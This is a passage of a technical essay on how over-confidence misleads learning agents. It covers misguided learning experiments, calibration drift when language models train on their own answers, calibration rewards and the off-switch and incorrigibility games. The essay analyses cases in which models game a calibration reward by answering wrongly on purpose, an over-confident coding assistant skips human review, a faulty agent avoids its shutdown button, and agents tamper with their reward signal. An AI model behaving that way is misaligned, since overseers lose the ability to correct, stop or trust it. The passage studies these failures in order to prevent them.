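Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) model how such a person learns in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. The person's results depend on their ability, on an outside factor and on how well their action suits that factor. The person overestimates their ability and never revises the estimate, but learns about the outside factor by Bayes' rule, starting from a correct prior.

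Take a manager who decides how much freedom to give a team. The right amount equals the team's quality, and the results are

results = manager's ability + team's quality − ½ × |freedom − team's quality|

The manager's actual ability and the team's actual quality are both 0 on this scale, but the manager is certain that their own ability is 10. The table uses a simplification from Heidhues and colleagues, in which the manager keeps each level of freedom long enough for their belief about the team to settle.

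| Stage | Freedom given | Results expected | Average results | New belief about the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −6.7 |
| 2 | −6.7 | 3.3 | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| 3 | −11.1 | −1.1 | −5.6 | −14.1 |
| Limit | −20 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

At first the manager gives the team exactly the right amount of freedom, gets a result of 0 instead of the expected 10, and concludes that the team is poor. The manager then tightens control, which makes the results worse. The manager expected some decline from a poor team, but the results are lower still, so the manager concludes that the team is even worse. The manager's opinion of the team stops falling only when it is low enough to explain the damage caused by the tighter control.

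If company rules had fixed the level of freedom at 0, the belief would have stopped at −6.7 and the results would have stayed at 0. The manager therefore ended up with a worse belief and worse results because they could act on what they learned. Higher stakes make the error larger. If each unit of mismatch lowers results by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the belief ends at −50 and the results at −40.

Under-confidence does much less harm. A manager who puts their own ability at −10 at first sees better results than expected, concludes that the team's quality is 20 and gives it too much freedom. Disappointing results then lower the manager's estimate of the team to 6.7, where the loss is 3.3. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, with this kind of loss, an under-confident person's final loss never exceeds the size of their misjudgement. An over-confident person's final loss can be any multiple of their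 misjudgement.

The mistaken manager's forecasts also become accurate. In the limit, the manager expects −10 and gets −10. The results also scatter around the forecast as they should, so a statistical check comparing forecasts with results finds nothing wrong. Someone who monitors only how well an agent predicts its own results would see the prediction error shrink as the agent's belief got worse.

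The spiral arises only if the best action depends on the outside factor and depends much less, or in the opposite direction, on ability. If only the sum of the two matters, the errors cancel. For example, a person who overrates their own strength and underrates a partner's by the same amount still judges the pair's combined strength correctly and chooses the right effort.

### Tests with people

Two experiments tested whether people behave this way. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) ran one of them, *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, online with 189 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker took five short verbal reasoning tests. A "computerised marker" gave credit for only half of the correct answers. The workers saw only their marks and didn't know the proportion. After each test they bid money for a chance to take another with full marking. The bid showed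 how many answers they thought they could get right, and so how harsh they thought the marker was.

The effect was small. Among over-confident workers, the estimated share of correct answers that earned credit fell by about 0.05 over the five rounds, according to the statistical model. The first and fifth rounds did not differ significantly when compared directly, although estimates after the rounds in between were about 0.04 lower. Over-confident workers also cut the time they spent on each test faster than the others, by about 14 seconds a round, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Marray and colleagues found no reliable effect in workers who were not over-confident, but there were only about 40 of them.

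The experiment may understate the effect, because workers made their first bid after seeing their first mark. In the theory, the first disappointment changes beliefs the most, and the experiment had no measurement from before it.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, studied the question in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. They gave 171 men an intelligence test and, a week later, asked each man how he thought he had ranked. Each man then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess, he saw a score that depended on the number, how close his guess was, and his actual rank in the test. He also had tables showing which combinations of rank and number would produce each score.

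The 79 over-confident men overestimated their rank by an average of about 30 percentile points. Their first guesses were right on average because the experimenters had told everyone to start at 0. Their second, third and fourth guesses were too low by 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5. Under-confident men guessed too high and then moved back towards the truth, as the theory predicts.

In control rounds, the score after each later guess still depended only on the first guess. Over-confident men showed no continuing drift in these rounds, so the feedback loop caused the drift, not repeated guessing. This control makes the Bonn experiment the stronger evidence for the mechanism, although its subjects were mostly male students and each spiral lasted only four guesses.

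The drift was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, because some men revised their opinion of themselves. The share with an accurate view of their rank rose from 7.6% to 25% during the session. In a later version, where the score depended on a stranger's rank instead, over-confident subjects lowered their estimate more readily and drifted less. The harm thus depended on how firmly people held the original mistake. A designer can produce the same rigidity in software by fixing an estimate so that the agent can't update it. An agent with a fixed, inflated estimate of its own accuracy would fit the theory's assumption more closely than most people do.

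### Strong or over-confident

A strong prior is often right, and when it is, it prevents pointless experiments. If arm B really pays 1% of the time, pulling it 164 times instead of A loses about 80 payouts. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, earlier work on bandits had already shown that an agent can act optimally and still end up with false beliefs, because the experiments needed to correct them would lose more reward than they are likely to gain.

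The objection is sound for actions that are harmful or irreversible. An assistant that has never deleted a production database shouldn't try it just to check its prior. The objection is much weaker when trials sacrifice little reward and the agent will run for a long time. With the Beta(2, 3) prior, two trial pulls of B sacrifice 0.2 in expected reward. By the agent's own estimate, there is a 20% chance that both pay out, which would raise B's estimated rate to 57%. The expected gain makes up for the loss after about 14 further steps. Beyond that point, a greedy agent that skips the trial gives up expected reward by its own estimate, even though nothing is wrong with its prior. Continual learners run for a long time, so more experiments are worthwhile for them.

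Every practical model leaves something out, but some misspecified models do no harm. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of an agent that assumes the wrong kind of random shocks but still learns correctly how long their effects last. The paper also derives an upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose in the long run because its model is wrong. A simplification is dangerous when it concerns something that determines which action is best.

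A strong prior is over-confident when its certainty exceeds what its sources justify. The Beta(1, 99) prior can be justified or over-confident, depending on where it came from. An agent that starts with every payout rate equally likely, pulls B 98 times and sees 98 failures will hold exactly this belief, and its confidence comes from evidence. If a designer chose the same numbers on a hunch, the agent would act identically, but without evidence to support its confidence.

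Calibration can distinguish these cases if there are many similar beliefs to check. Suppose an agent holds a Beta(1, 99) prior for each of a thousand arms, and trials show that one arm succeeds more than half the time. The prior put the probability of this at 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for each arm, so it was over-confident, even though the belief that an arm is bad was right for the other 999.

A well-founded prior can also become over-confident when the environment changes, even if the agent's numbers stay the same. If B gave no reward during those 98 pulls and a repair then raised its reward rate to 80%, the tally still counts the old failures in full. The agent would need the same 164 pulls as before to come to prefer B, and a greedy agent never makes them.

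## How neural networks become over-confident as they train on

A neural network can become over-confident even when the world does not change, because further training can raise its confidence without new evidence that its answers are right.

### How a network's prior differs from a Bayesian one

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that three open models stated alongside their answers to maths questions, before any further reinforcement learning. This stated confidence is one part of the starting output distribution that serves as a network's prior. It was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

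This looks like an over-confident prior, but training doesn't revise it as Bayes' rule would. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the same factor whatever the prior. Language models usually learn from rewards by policy gradients, which make outputs with above-average reward more likely. If a model chooses among a few options by turning scores into probabilities, the expected push on an option's score is

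push = probability of the option × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model is right half the time and states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.50. A reward that penalises the squared error of the stated confidence is about 0.20 higher on average for 0.50. If the model already states 0.50 on half of its answers, the push towards 0.50 is about 0.051. If it does so on only 1% of them, the push is about 0.002, or 25 times smaller, even though the difference in reward is the same. In one respect a network is better off than a Bayesian who assigns zero probability to some possibilities, because it rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

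A neural network that trains on the same example twice updates its weights twice, whereas a Bayesian reasoner counts each piece of evidence only once. The network can also change by training on its own answers, although a Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from consulting its own beliefs.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test of Bayesian updating that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A Bayesian's expected posterior equals its prior, so the prior alone can't predict which way the belief will move. The test records a model's belief before and after it reasons at length or reads evidence, then fits a line that predicts the change from the starting belief. If beliefs that start at 0.8 tend to end at 0.9, and those that start at 0.2 tend to end at 0.1, the slope is about 0.33. A positive slope means that the model tends to entrench its initial belief. The score covers changes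 of belief during reasoning, whereas a continual learner's weights change too.

### Five rounds of training on its own answers

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tracked a model's confidence as it trained repeatedly on its own output. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on those answers for two full passes (epochs). The updated model answered the same questions again, and the cycle ran for five rounds. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and tested every version of the model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

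They separated discrimination from overall confidence, which they call temperature. A temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If two options have odds of 9 to 1, a temperature of 2 reduces them to 3 to 1, so the favourite drops from 90% to 75%. The original model had an average confidence of 96.3% on the test questions but got 57.3% of them right, so the team first calibrated it with a temperature of about 10.5. They then applied the same temperature to the final model and measured how far its average confidence exceeded its accuracy.

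Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, and the drop in AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704 was within the noise, but confidence rose by 0.049. Without the initial calibration, this rise would have been easy to miss. Raw calibration error increased by only 0.015, because the original model was already so confident that it had little room to become more so.

The ranking did get worse among the model's most confident answers, which matter most to a user who relies on high confidence. On the 120 questions where the model was surest, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% after five rounds.

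### Why self-training sharpened the model

Training on one's own answers may seem bound to make a model surer of them, but Sumit and colleagues show that it isn't. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and trains on one answer drawn from this distribution. If it draws A, training pushes A's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it draws B, training pushes A's score down in proportion to 0.7. The average push is

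0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The model draws the common answer more often, but each draw of the rare answer has a larger effect, and the two cancel exactly. In general, with ∇ for the direction in which a change of weights raises a quantity fastest,

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. Majority-vote training lacks this balance because it rewards the most common answer every time. The argument rules out a built-in drift at the start of each step, but it covers only the average push, so chance can still move the model.

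The experiment did not meet the argument's conditions in two ways. First, the model trained twice on each answer. By the second pass it had already moved towards that answer, so the answer was no longer a fresh sample from its current distribution. Second, the answers came from truncated sampling, a common setting that keeps only the smallest set of most likely next tokens with at least 95% of the probability. If one token has 96%, the sampler always picks it, so the alternatives never appear in training to offset the push towards it. The sampler had only one token to choose from at 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, because a sharper model more often gives a single token at least 95%.

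The entropy of the model's own answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Sumit and colleagues then removed each cause separately.

| Training | Share of entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half of the answers | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
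| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

The third row has the same number of training steps as one pass over all the answers, so it tests whether a single pass helps only because it involves less training. Repetition therefore accounts for most of the sharpening. With both causes removed, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 nats at the start to 0.296 after four rounds. That run and the one with exact sampling and two passes each had only one seed, but the flat entropy is what the argument predicts.

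In the same run, however, calibration changed even though entropy stayed stable, and the model ended 0.073 under-confident on the multiple-choice test. A developer who checks only the entropy of a model's written answers could therefore miss a change in calibration.

### Remedies and recalibration without labels

The remedies that Sumit and colleagues tested either kept overall confidence near its calibrated level or improved discrimination. None did both.

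| Training | Drift in confidence | AUROC | Accuracy on the surest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| One pass per round | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Skipping tokens predicted with over 90% confidence | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Bonus for entropy | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
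| Half of the answers from an answer key | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Focal loss and taking two samples were the only remedies in the table that improved AUROC significantly. Both made the model under-confident, as did mixing in correct answers, the standard defence against the collapse of self-trained models. Keeping only the answers the model was surest of left it more over-confident than keeping a random half did, though this test used one seed.

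A change in overall confidence is easy to correct without new labels. The developer calibrates the original model once on labelled questions and records its average entropy on a set of test questions. After each round of training, the developer picks the temperature that brings the new model back to that entropy on the same questions. In all but one of the training variants, the resulting calibration error was within 0.010 of the error achieved with fresh labels. For focal loss, the error was 0.147 with the old temperature, 0.094 with the new one and 0.091 with fresh labels. Recalibration also preserved the better ranking that focal loss produced.

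Entropy matching assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. That assumption was right here because accuracy didn't change. But a continual learner that improves should become more certain, and entropy matching would hold its confidence down. If the questions stayed the same but the right answers changed, it would restore the old confidence when the model should be less confident. Sumit and colleagues acknowledge that their loop has no external learning signal, so it can't show how the remedies behave when a model is also learning something true. The effects are also small, and the comparison of remedies covers only one model.

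### Why a right-or-wrong reward allows confident guessing

Many models train on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.60 whether it states a confidence of 0.60 or 0.99. The reward also favours guessing over saying "I don't know", because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.10, while "I don't know" gets 0.

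A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is

- at a stated confidence of 0.60: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- at a stated confidence of 0.99: 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99² ≈ 0.39

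In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract this penalty from the right-or-wrong reward. The expected total is then 0.36 for honest confidence and about 0.21 for bluffing. They prove that the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true chance that it is right.

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method, called RLCR, reduced calibration error on a question-answering task to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward. On six other datasets, right-or-wrong training raised calibration error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large, so the improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of questions.

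### When a calibration reward backfires

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. The table compares this trick with honest attempts.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 20% chance | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
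| Right-or-wrong minus Brier penalty | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.16 | −0.24 | 0 |

With the single penalty, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p², so the model always benefits from trying. Doubling the penalty changes the average reward to p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions.

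*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training with only the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. Compared with right-or-wrong training, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy on one question-answering dataset from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The single penalty caused no such collapse.

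The training algorithm can also undermine a proper scoring rule, as GRPO does by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a group contains the forecasts 0.90 and 0.99. Under a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, 0.99 scores 0.095 more than 0.90 if the event happens and 2.303 less if it doesn't. The forecast of 0.99 therefore scores worse on average, because 0.9 × 0.095 is less than 0.1 × 2.303. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, and since the event is nine times as likely to happen as not, 0.99 then gets the higher average reward.

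Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, confirmed that this matters in practice. In a simulation, GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest or highest value available. When a language model trained with GRPO predicted the results of gene experiments, its calibration error was 0.29. Training without the division gave an error of 0.04 and about the same accuracy.

*ConfClip* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed because of a related fault. The reward was the model's confidence when its answer was right and the negative of that confidence when it was wrong. On hard problems, nearly every answer in a group was wrong, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 scored higher than one with 0.9, and training reinforced the less confident answer. The model soon produced only wrong answers, with very low confidence. Limiting how much confidence could change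 the reward prevented the collapse.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewards for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is over-confident. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its over-confidence grew. With RLCR, the model was less over-confident but learned less maths. They therefore had the model state its confidence after its answer, and applied the accuracy reward only to the answer and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy was about equal to that of ordinary training and 4.3 points higher than with RLCR.

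Their result is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy and doesn't show whether training reaches it. But accuracy doesn't always fall. When Wang and colleagues trained models of the same size, RLCR scored 65.3% on maths benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for right-or-wrong training.

If several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the full right-or-wrong reward. The best policy can therefore put all its probability on one of them, but it doesn't have to, so the further claim by Ma and colleagues that it must is too strong.

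Stated confidence remains clustered around a few values after training, which is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues found that an RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted probability among a few favoured confidence values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

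To fix this, they broaden the prior before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, which still average 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns the reasoning only from right answers, so it can learn to express doubt about mistakes without copying them. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on maths fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the error was still 0.18.

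Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, instead blame having the model write its confidence as a number. They reserve one token for high confidence and one for low, and measure confidence as the high-confidence token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. This share varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly even if the model would never have written a particular number.

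All these rewards depend on correctly marked answers. If a coding assistant's log records every kept patch as a success, training with a proper scoring rule teaches the assistant to predict whether programmers will keep a patch. The assistant could then be perfectly calibrated about the observed reward but badly over-confident about the true reward.

### Over-estimated values

Agents that carry value estimates can become over-confident simply by choosing the highest one. Take two actions that are both worth 0, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four combinations and −1 in the fourth, so its average is

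¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5

Neither estimate is biased, but picking the higher one favours positive errors. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages about 0.998.

In Q-learning, the error spreads because the agent uses the highest estimate in the next state as part of the target for the current one. If it multiplies future reward by 0.9, an error of 0.5 in one state adds 0.45 to the target for the state before it. Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. If their errors are independent, the expected value in the example is 0, the correct value.

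Acting tends to correct optimistic errors. An agent that estimates an action's reward at +1 when it is actually 0 will try the action and lower its estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.90 after one try and to about 0.12 after twenty. A pessimistic error can last because the agent avoids the action, as the greedy agent did when it never pulled arm B. Methods that deliberately use the lower of two estimates therefore risk replacing an optimistic error that experience would correct with a pessimistic one that it may not.

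An agent can correct an over-optimistic estimate only if it can try the action and the reward it observes is right. An agent that learns from a fixed log never tries the over-valued action. In the house robot example, the faulty shower sensor would produce a high reward that matched the robot's estimate, even though that estimate was far too high.

### Early experience and the loss of plasticity

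A network can also fail to correct an error after the evidence has arrived. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues took an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot and updated its network 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience, then let training continue normally. The agent still had difficulty learning after hundreds of thousands of new steps. In another test, an agent that had trained too heavily on its early data performed badly, but a fresh network learned well from the data that agent had collected, so the problem was in the original network. Periodically resetting the network's last layers while keeping the stored experience improved results on several standard tasks.

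*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published by Dohare and colleagues in 2024, showed a slower decline. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new. Their network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Although the tasks didn't get harder, its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model. Reinitialising a small number of little-used units throughout training preserved the network's ability to learn.

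*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing et al., 2024) found that value estimates grew far too large when a network trained many times on little data. Repeated updates can inflate the estimates faster than new experience corrects them. Keeping the magnitude of the network's internal features fixed let agents learn without resets. Over-estimation therefore explains some of the primacy bias that earlier work had attributed to overfitting to early experience.

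None of these three studies tested a language model, so they don't show how quickly a coding assistant would lose plasticity. Resets also work better for agents that store their past experience, because they can use it to relearn what a reset erases. An agent that keeps what it has learned only in its weights would lose it.

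## When the agent is over-confident about its own reward signal

An agent that learns well from new evidence can still misread it if the agent is too confident that its reward channel works. It then treats a falsely high reward reading as evidence that its action was good, and repeats the action to get more reward.

### One high reading

Suppose the house robot enters a room it has never visited. It gives a 1% chance that standing there has a high true reward. It also gives some probability c that its sensor is corrupt in this room and shows "high" whatever the truth. The sensor shows "high". A high true reward always produces this reading, and a low one produces it only if the sensor is corrupt, so

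P(true reward is high | reading is high) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × c)

The robot can then read the sensor again or consult an independent check that is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how strongly the robot believes in the high reward for different values of c.

| Prior chance of corruption (c) | After one high reading | After a thousand | If the check then shows "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
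| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Repeated readings don't change the odds that the reward is real, because the sensor is certain to give the same reading whether the reward is real or the sensor is corrupt. A "low" result from the check divides the odds that the reward is high by nine, because that result is nine times as likely when the reward is low as when it is high. A robot that gives corruption zero probability can only conclude that the check was wrong. Q-learning and similar methods behave like this robot because they don't consider the possibility of corruption.

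These beliefs determine where the robot goes. Suppose a high reward is 1, a low one is 0, and the kitchen reliably gives 0.8. If c is 0.1%, the robot expects 0.91 from the new room and moves in. If c is 5%, it expects 0.17 and stays in the kitchen. When c is 0.1%, the check lowers the robot's expectation to 0.53, so it returns to the kitchen even though it still assigns the high reward a probability slightly above one half.

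A c of 0.1% is reasonable if faults are that rare. Among 1,000 such rooms, about 10 would have a high true reward and 1 would have a false high reading, so 10 of the 11 high readings would be genuine. If the real fault rate is 5%, there are about 50 false readings and only one high reading in six is genuine, but the robot still gives each one a 0.91 probability of being genuine. Raising c helps in this example, but it guarantees nothing in the worst case, because the CR agent allowed for corruption and could still have almost the largest possible regret.

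### Why an unsure agent accepts correction

An agent can also infer its reward from what people say and do, in which case a correction is evidence about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such an agent has a reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot considers an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

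Suppose a coding assistant wants to change live code. The change is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and a programmer who reviews it makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Assistant's confidence that the change is good | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |

When the assistant is more than about 95% confident that a change is good, it bypasses the review because it expects the programmer's mistakes to do more harm than the programmer's corrections do good. If it is 99% confident but only 70% of such changes are good, it earns an average of 1.0 when it could have earned 5.7.

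Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Between these extremes, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

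σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The sensitivity is how much the chance of permission rises as U rises. If the person decides at random, it is zero, and the person's decision gives the robot no reason to accept being switched off. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and only the loss from the person's mistakes remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who communicates preferences to the robot. If that person is not fully rational, the robot will again leave its switch working only if it is uncertain.

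In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, so designers can't solve over-confidence by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Deference is also sometimes a bad idea; in their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the toddler.

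The game is a poor model of a continual learner because it has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An assistant that has watched a team for a year has many other sources, and it will usually have become more certain too.

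That certainty may not be justified, because one action can fit several goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action is optimal under both the true goal and another one, a robot that sees the action will still be less than 100% sure of the true goal, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, if the true goal has one best action, the other goal has two, and the person takes the action that is best for both, a robot that started out 50% sure of the true goal becomes only 67% sure.

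### When the agent's model of people is wrong

An agent's uncertainty leads it to defer to people only if it is uncertain about the thing it has wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can override orders given by mistake.

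The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant judges code only by speed and brevity. One version of a function is the worst on both, a second is in the middle and a third is the best. A programmer orders the second version because only that one works with an older library. The third version is best if the programmer wants fast, short code, and the first is best if they want the opposite, so no weighting of the two features makes the second the single best choice. The assistant therefore overrides the order however often the programmer repeats it.

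In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards models with more features.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the robot's model includes every relevant feature, the actions nearly always match. A lower match rate therefore suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

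*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can defeat both the theory and the test. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person who knows the risky action's value gives the agent an order. In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error that makes the −50 appear as +54. The agent then values the risky action above the safe one in either case, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

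A correct agent earns 1.5 on average and a faulty one −24, so the game has an expected value of about −1.05. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. The agent is uncertain about the person's preferences but assigns zero probability to an error in its own reward function, like the robot with c = 0.

Carey then makes the agent obey the shutdown command automatically. People can now get an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any agent that takes the risky one. But the faulty agent avoids the situation in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the agent for shutting down isn't reliable either. A large reward makes correct agents shut down too, and a reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect fails if avoiding the shutdown button brings even a slight benefit.

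The test by Milli and colleagues can't detect every such error. In another of Carey's examples, the agent cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's choices perfectly throughout the trial period, then always performs the bad one. If the good action was "shut down", the agent will never obey that command.

Carey's games show that these failures are possible, not that they are common. With a fault rate below about 6%, the first game has a positive expected value even without a shutdown button. Whatever the exact rate, he recommends a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, which works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

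### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong, like the one that allowed only for payout rates of 1% and 5%, needs to measure how badly they fit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that measures this directly. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses include height above the table.

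The robot assumes that people choose low-cost actions more often:

P(action | hypothesis, β) is proportional to e^(−β × cost of the action under that hypothesis)

β ranges from 0, for a person who acts at random, to large values, for one who nearly always does what the hypothesis recommends. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the person's preferences and call it situational confidence. If the estimate is low under every hypothesis, the robot doesn't understand what the person wants.

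Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about the three versions of the function, "faster and shorter is better" and "slower and longer is better". Both give the middle version a cost of 1, and they assign costs of 0 and 2 to the other two versions in opposite orders. If β is 3, the programmer should pick the middle version only 4.7% of the time, compared with 33% if β is 0. Each time the programmer picks it, the evidence favours β = 0 over β = 3 by a factor of 7, so three such choices in a row favour it by about 350 to 1. An assistant with β fixed at 3 would keep giving its two hypotheses equal probability and never detect that both fit badly.

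The same measure could detect Carey's sign error. The faulty agent believes that the risky action is always better, so it expects an order for the safe one less than 0.5% of the time, but people give that order half the time. The measure wouldn't detect the confused action names, because in that case the agent's predictions fit perfectly.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method only on motion planning with a few possible preferences. They warn that a robot may fit a single input well enough with the wrong hypothesis and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. Milli and colleagues recommend richer models for better obedience, but richer models also make this error more likely, so the robot needs more varied input to detect the gaps that remain.

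### Does reward mean the task or the signal?

So far the agent's error has been to trust a faulty signal too much. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent might come to treat the signal itself as its goal. Designers send a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

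In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the paper's conclusion rests on six assumptions. In outline, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, so it considers both that reward means a completed task and that reward means whatever number arrives.
2. It plans under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of testing its hypotheses.
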